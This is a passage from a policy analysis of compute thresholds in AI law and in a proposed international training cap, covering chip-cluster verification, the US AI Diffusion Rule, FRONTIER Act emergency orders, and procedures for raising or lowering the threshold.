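| 10,000 | Probably easy | 2.3 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 12 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult below this size | 8 months | 4 months |
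| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 4 years | 2 years |

The easiest sites to find are those that could break the cap within hours, so inspectors would need to be there before a run began. The greatest concern is probably a hidden cluster of 100 to 1,000 chips, which may be small enough to avoid notice but could reach the cap in weeks or months. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, which many governments and companies could afford.

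Scher and colleagues rely on other controls to find these clusters. Each state would have 120 days to locate its clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory. Governments could also use sales records, whistleblowers, interviews with data centre technicians and short-notice inspections.

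The 16-chip limit is a compromise. A lower limit would slow secret training further, but states would have to find even smaller clusters. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that 16 is twice the limit the book of the same name described as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say the limit might need to fall to eight.

American rules have used much higher limits. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a computing cluster only if it could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which is more than 6,000 times the MIRI limit at 16-bit speed. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. At the 8-bit speed in the table, that many chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. These limits suited rules about models trained with 10^26 operations, but they are too high for a treaty with a cap a hundred times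 lower.

### How ready is the technology?

A chip that could reliably report its workload would make much of this inspection unnecessary, but today's chips have only limited security features. Scher and colleagues conclude that gathering chips into monitored facilities is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them.

A 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring features that could withstand tampering by a capable government that would face serious consequences if caught. It estimated that weaker versions were possible in months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought that the full two to five years probably still lay ahead. They were more hopeful about adding such features to existing chips, which they thought might take one to two years if states were already tracking the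 chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology, such as security features inside chips and monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several methods together is sensible because a state would have to defeat all of them to hide a violation. But much of the technology still has to be built and tested against a determined opponent.

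Verification is therefore plausible for large, declared sites if states accept intrusive inspections, but much less certain for small or hidden ones. A treaty definition can't remove that uncertainty, but it can avoid adding to it by counting only what inspectors could realistically check.

### The export licence for model weights

In two American texts, legislators and officials went beyond disclosure and used a compute threshold to restrict something, so the texts offer some evidence about how such restrictions work. The older one, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

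The Bureau would instead have presumed approval for the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and many transfers to companies based there would have needed no individual licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes the system as a three-tier global licensing framework.

The rule also came close to restricting training. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a warning to cloud companies about helping certain foreign customers train models above the threshold. Companies in partner countries that received advanced chips under a licence exception also had to certify that they wouldn't rent customers based outside those countries enough computing power to train such a model. A cloud company would therefore have needed to estimate the total computing power its customer would use before the training run finished.

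Several features of this system would suit a cap. An exporter had to get permission first, and an unconvincing application would fail. The Bureau justified this strictness partly on the grounds that leaked weights are hard to recall, and the same reasoning supports stopping a dangerous run before it produces any weights. An exporter could classify its own model or ask the Bureau for a ruling, so it could learn in advance how the rule applied. The rule also explained how to count compute in much more detail than the executive order that introduced the 10^26 figure, which supports the view that a restriction needs a fuller definition than a reporting duty does.

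The main obstacle to reuse is that the rule exempted every model with published weights. The Bureau's reasons were reasonable for an export control. It knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of access for small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risk at that time. Requiring a licence for weights that anyone can already download would also achieve little. But under a training cap, the same exemption would make an otherwise illegal run legal if the developer published the weights, and publication is the hardest outcome to reverse.

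The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, so each new open release could exempt more closed models. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid restricting what is freely available elsewhere. The exemption would not work for a training cap, because a developer can't know before training how capable its model will be, or what others will have published by the time training ends.

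Developers could also train a published model further without a licence, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The Bureau wanted to let people adapt open models for useful purposes. In a cap, an allowance that grew with the size of the base model would permit the most extra training on the models furthest above the limit.

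Even this careful text was slightly inconsistent about its main threshold. The Bureau's explanation refers in one place to models trained with "more than" 10^26 operations and in another to those trained with 10^26 "or more". The Bureau notes that developers set a compute budget at the beginning of training, so a developer could plan for exactly 10^26 operations and be unsure whether it needed a licence. It could have asked the Bureau, but under a treaty the two governments concerned might give different answers.

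The rule shows how it was drafted but not how it would have worked in practice, because the Commerce Department abandoned it two days before exporters had to start complying on 15 May 2025.

In March 2026, the Bureau withdrew a replacement rule from White House review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make risk-based decisions about compliance. That may work for exporters when the government has said it won't enforce the original rule, but states in a treaty would need to know whether a ban was in force.

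### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act's official text contains the emergency power that PolicyRisk reported. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because it covers "development", this power is closer to a power to stop training than anything else in the American texts.

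The Secretary could act before completing a full finding, but the order would not last long:

- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lapses after 45 days at the latest.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
- A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and lapses after 90 days.
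- The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding each time.

If a developer waited until the tenth day to request a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary would have only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. After it lapsed, the Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order unless the facts were materially different.

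At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also says section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill expressly applies this limit to the President.

These terms would be unsuitable for a cap. They require the government to prove an imminent danger, whereas a cap is useful because it applies without that proof. The restriction also ends unless the Secretary renews it, so a delay or a change of policy would let the developer continue. Automatic expiry is a reasonable way to protect a company from an unjustified order by its own government, but in a treaty it would give every state a simple way to let a restriction expire. A cap should stay in force unless the parties agree to change it.

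It's also unclear whether the power would cover a first training run before it passed the threshold. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that an unfinished model trained with half that many isn't a frontier model yet, even if it plans to continue training. The government could reply that the developer was already developing one.

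The MIRI draft proposes a treaty body with the power to pause training, and other parts of section 8 would be useful to it. Each order must name the developer and the model, describe the activity that creates the risk, and state the conditions for lifting the restriction. This solves the problem of notice for that developer, because it knows exactly what to stop. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and helps to break it. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

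Congress may still change the text. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models after the OpenAI incident. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

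A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give similar emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also describes a duty on developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. A treaty could include the same duty, since an order to pause a training run achieves little if the developer can't carry it out.

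The FRONTIER Act's most useful wording for treaty drafters concerns modified models. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an emergency order on a model also covers any model made by changing the original's weights, including by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or merging. It also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, which would include many cases of distillation. "In substantial part" is vague, but the Secretary could define it more precisely in each order.

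The bill's drafters described modified models far more clearly here than in their counting rule, which relies on the faulty definition of "substantial modification". They may not have intended this contrast, and the emergency power deals with dangerous models regardless of their exact operation count. Still, negotiators looking for language on modified models should start with section 8, because the drafters had to consider there how a developer might continue the same work under another name.

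## Who may change the threshold, and in which direction?

A compute threshold that suits today's models will probably be wrong within a few years, so every instrument needs a way to change it. As the leading models use more compute, a fixed disclosure trigger covers more and more ordinary ones, and officials who want to supervise only the leading models have to raise it. A fixed training cap permits more capable models as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, so states that want to hold capability down have to lower it.

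An updating clause copied from a disclosure law could therefore move a cap in the wrong direction, or too slowly to matter.

### The domestic updating clauses

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

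The clause gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as example reasons for changing the threshold, but it doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms would normally justify lowering it. But "state of the art" could also mean the level of the best current models, which would justify raising it. This ambiguity is manageable in the EU because a single institution proposes the change. In a treaty, one government could cite the phrase to lower the cap while another cited it to raise it.

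The Commission can change its non-binding guidelines by itself, including the 10^23 figure and the one-third rule for modifiers. This is the quickest procedure in any of these instruments.

In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. According to the law firm Goodwin, the department has to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of industry and academics, how easily a developer can tell whether it is covered, and the "external verifiability" of that answer. The last two criteria would suit a cap well, because a developer would need to know before training whether it was covered, and a rival government would need to be able to check. No other domestic updating clause mentions verifiability.

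New York's law lets a state agency make rules, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute. An agency generally can't change a number in a statute unless the legislature clearly gave it that power, so the safest assumption is that changing the threshold would require a new law.

The FRONTIER Act bill has the most detailed clause on changing the threshold, but the clause is the least suitable for a cap. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could change the compute threshold by regulation, but only to increase it. The Under Secretary would have to review it at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising or keeping it. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising from then on.

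The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which doesn't fit its own criteria. The Under Secretary must aim for a threshold that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. If such advances made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the criteria would require a lower threshold, but the official could only decline to raise it. The drafters probably wanted to assure small developers that no official could bring them under the law later. That assurance is fair when the obligation is paperwork, but in a cap the same clause would let one official permit larger training runs without giving anyone the power to restrict them.

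| Instrument | Who can change the compute figure | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Either | "When necessary" |
| Commission guidelines | Commission alone | Either | Any time |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after advice from an agency | Either | Advice every year |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably only the legislature | Either | No fixed date |
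| FRONTIER Act bill | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |

### The argument over 10^25

The EU's experience shows that a threshold can be slow to change even when one institution can start the process. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the 10^25 figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

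The internal note that gave low priority to designation criteria also listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. It doesn't appear to have adopted one by early December 2026, about 16 months after the first report.

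The case for raising the threshold is strong if the aim is to single out the leading models. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25. Those were among the largest models when EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so the threshold was then between a fifth and a half of the compute used to train the leading models. By mid-2025 the list contained 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that another 22 had reached that level.

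The French company Mistral would gain from a higher threshold. The list includes two of its models, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, both would have fallen below it, and the only models with a numerical estimate still covered would have been xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The list stops in mid-2025, and the number has probably grown a good deal since. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the American figure of 10^26 by the start of 2027 (with a range of roughly 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds.

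A similar argument has begun in Washington. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold would burden smaller developers, since the leading models now use around 10^27 FLOP.

In each of these disputes the pressure has been to raise the threshold, and much of it has come from governments and advisers concerned about the cost to companies. Negotiators should expect at least as much resistance to lowering a cap, because each reduction would forbid training runs that were previously legal.

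### How fast a cap would have to fall

The size of each reduction depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year. It puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold, and stresses that the data are poor.

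The table applies that range, and the older threefold estimate by Ho and colleagues, to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would take to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. It assumes 8-bit training at half the chips' rated speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after two years, to hold ability constant | What an unchanged 10^24 cap would allow after two years, in today's terms | Time on 16 H100s after two years |
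|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | 6 months |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 | 12 weeks |
| 10× | 10^22 | 10^26 | 1 week |
| 50× | 4 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 7 hours |

At the central estimate, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as those at today's American disclosure threshold, so the cap would have to fall to prevent this. A disclosure trigger would have to rise to keep the same ratio to the largest training runs. Epoch AI's 2025 projections assume that these runs grow 4.6-fold a year, so a trigger at 10^25 would have to reach about 2.1 × 10^26 over the same two years.

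The last column is more worrying, because a lower cap doesn't help if nobody can detect the run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold for monitored clusters, but that they must also find and monitor ever smaller ones. If a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

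Estimates of the yearly rate disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the least training compute used to reach a given level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. A weighted average across levels gives 60-fold a year, while the median gives 16-fold. This catch-up rate is the right kind of measure for a cap, but it is a weak basis for a legal formula because the result changes almost fourfold with the method of averaging.

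*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists lower figures, including an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months, which is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Progress may also be slower under a cap, because some of the measured progress may have come from training larger models, which a cap would stop. Epoch AI discusses experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The same research estimates a yearly gain of only 2.23-fold for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. But that estimate is extrapolated from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP and leaves out better data and post-training, so it is probably too low.

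The MIRI draft would slow progress further by restricting research. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. If they worked, the cap could fall much more slowly than the table suggests, but negotiators couldn't know this in advance.

### Cheaper chips are a different matter

Training a model of a given ability has become cheaper for several reasons, but only those that reduce the number of operations needed bear on a cap. If the training cost falls to a sixth in a year because cheaper chips halve the price of each operation and developers need a third as many operations, the cap should fall to a third of its previous level.

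*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, separates these effects for running finished models. The researchers used only openly available models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was around threefold a year. This figure measures the operations needed to use a model, so treaty drafters shouldn't base a training cap on it, although people sometimes cite it alongside estimates for training.

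The EU clause and the FRONTIER Act bill both list hardware efficiency among the reasons to revise a threshold, and the bill adds development costs and inflation. These reasons make sense when the aim is to spare small companies. For a cap, falling prices matter mainly to inspectors, because more organisations will be able to afford a training run near the limit.

### When training compute becomes a poorer guide

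Lowering the threshold helps only while training compute remains a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Researchers already disagreed about this in 2024. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the best available first filter for choosing which models to examine, but shouldn't determine which precautions a developer takes. Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was so uncertain and changeable that thresholds in their existing form would probably fail. MIRI cites both papers when it lists the weaknesses of its own thresholds.

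In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that training thresholds could stop working as a method of governance if developers put their extra compute into inference, the computation a model uses to produce answers, instead of larger training runs. Developers had found that a model often does better when it works on a problem for longer. The effect on thresholds would be less clear if developers used inference during training, for example to write trial answers for reinforcement learning. A counting rule can include inference done during training, but not the computing that users will do after release.

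Later evidence supports the concern. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. For models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI gave no figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, because their scores also reflect the compute used for that reasoning. In its February 2026 article, Epoch AI says models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. It adds that existing estimates of progress don't fully capture gains from post-training, since developers publish too little about it.

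A treaty could respond by trying to limit inference as well. Barnett expects that governments might have to monitor how people run permitted models if running them for longer made them dangerous. He also points out that dangerous amounts of inference might need so much compute that only large clusters, already under monitoring, could supply it.

A less intrusive response would be to test permitted models under demanding conditions, with plenty of time and good tools, and lower the training cap if the results were alarming. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body require tests of any model from a declared run and use the results to decide whether to revise the thresholds. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. The main weakness is that a lower cap would not affect models that developers have already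 trained, so the tests would need to leave a wide margin.

### Lowering the cap

The MIRI draft lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change the FLOP thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the approval of both the United States and China in the Executive Council.

This is quick enough, but the default is wrong for a reduction. If either government withholds its approval, the old, higher cap returns after a month, so a developer could wait until then. It would be safer if a reduction stayed in force until the Council agreed to reverse it, and if an increase took effect only after the Council agreed to it. The draft also doesn't limit the emergency power to reductions, although the power's purpose suggests that the drafters had reductions in mind.

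Ordinary changes would be slower. The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years, and a tenfold yearly improvement compounds to a thousandfold in that time. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval might have to be shorter. The Council could act between conferences only if both governments agreed.

The threshold could also be set in a technical annex that states amend by vote. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. States first used it to add substances to the convention's lists of chemicals after the 2018 Novichok poisonings in England. The change took effect about 20 months after the first proposal, in October 2018. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 46 in that time.

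Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit binds even states that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. A compute treaty could copy this rule, but the United States and China would probably refuse to let countries with no large AI developers outvote them. If the rule required both of their votes, either could block a change.

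Automatic reduction would avoid repeated votes, because states would agree once on a schedule, such as halving the cap each year, and would then need a decision only to stop it. Developers could plan several years ahead. The MIRI draft contains no such schedule, and one would be hard to write because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a cap that halved each year would be 25 times too high after two years. If research restrictions had almost stopped progress, the same schedule would forbid harmless runs.

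The related limits would have to fall too. A 10^24 FLOP cap that halved each year would drop below 10^22 FLOP in the seventh year. Under the draft's current figures, some prohibited runs would then be too small to need approval or monitoring.

States could instead tie the reduction to a measurement. Each year the technical body would find the fewest operations any approved run had used to reach a fixed standard on a set of tests, and lower the cap in proportion. Developers would then have a reason to make their methods look inefficient, so the body would need to run some of the training itself.

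Any procedure must also deal with runs already in progress. Suppose a developer has approval for 9 × 10^23 FLOP and has used 6 × 10^23 when the cap falls to 5 × 10^23. The 180-day delay in the FRONTIER Act bill would protect the developer, but it would also give everyone else six months to rush through runs at the old limit. A better rule would let approved runs already in progress finish unless inspectors saw a danger, and apply the lower cap to every run that had not begun.

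### Raising or ending the cap

States may be more willing to accept a cap if they can see how it might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at the exit terms of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. Those terms mostly covered withdrawal by individual states, and none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

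Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a compute limit. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it isn't tied to whether AI has become safe, and companies could prepare to start large runs the day after. A period without serious AI incidents would be easy to observe, but it would provide little evidence about the safety of larger models, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be the most accurate condition, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress.

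Finke therefore recommends postponing the definition. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

The strength of this plan is that governments wouldn't have to decide today what safe development requires. But if an extension needs everyone's agreement, a state that wants to resume training can refuse both the conditions and the extension, and wait for the cap to expire. Having the cap continue by default would prevent this. The plan also provides only for raising the cap. If training became ten times more efficient each year, an unchanged cap of 10^24 FLOP would after five years allow what 10^29 FLOP would achieve today. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the cap would allow the equivalent of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.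 The plan would therefore need a procedure for lowering the cap in the meantime, alongside Finke's organisation.

### Speed and consent

The fastest procedures bind states to limits they didn't individually approve, which governments rarely accept on security matters. Slower ones preserve each state's right to consent but could leave a cap far behind the technology.

| Design | How soon the cap could fall | What each state consents to | If states disagree |
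|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by unanimous agreement | Possibly years | Every change | Old cap stays |
| Annex amended by majority vote | Months | The voting rule | Majority decides |
| Emergency change in the MIRI draft | At once | A temporary change without a vote | Old cap returns after 30 days |
| Automatic reduction | On set dates | The schedule | Cap keeps falling |
| Fixed expiry | No reduction | The length of the term | Cap ends unless renewed |

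One reason to make the threshold easier to lower than to raise is that states can later raise a cap that is too low but can't undo the training of a dangerous model. Barnett classifies both algorithmic progress and the creation of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

Governments would still want protection against a technical body that lowered the cap without good reason. The treaty could limit how much the body may lower the cap on its own, for example to a threefold reduction in any 12 months, and require the Executive Council's approval for anything larger. A threefold limit would keep pace with the lower estimates of progress but not with Epoch AI's central one, so in a year of fast progress the two main governments would have to act together to lower the cap further.

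A state that strongly objected to a reduction could also withdraw. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. A major power leaving to train larger models would be unlikely to comply. Finke suggests four months' notice and limits withdrawal to extraordinary circumstances. This is because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no such country existed, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

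The longer notice period is safer if most capable states have joined, since it gives the other members time to negotiate before the cap stops binding the state that is leaving. It would also make some governments more reluctant to let anyone else lower the cap, because if they opposed the new limit, they would still have to obey it for a full year after giving notice.
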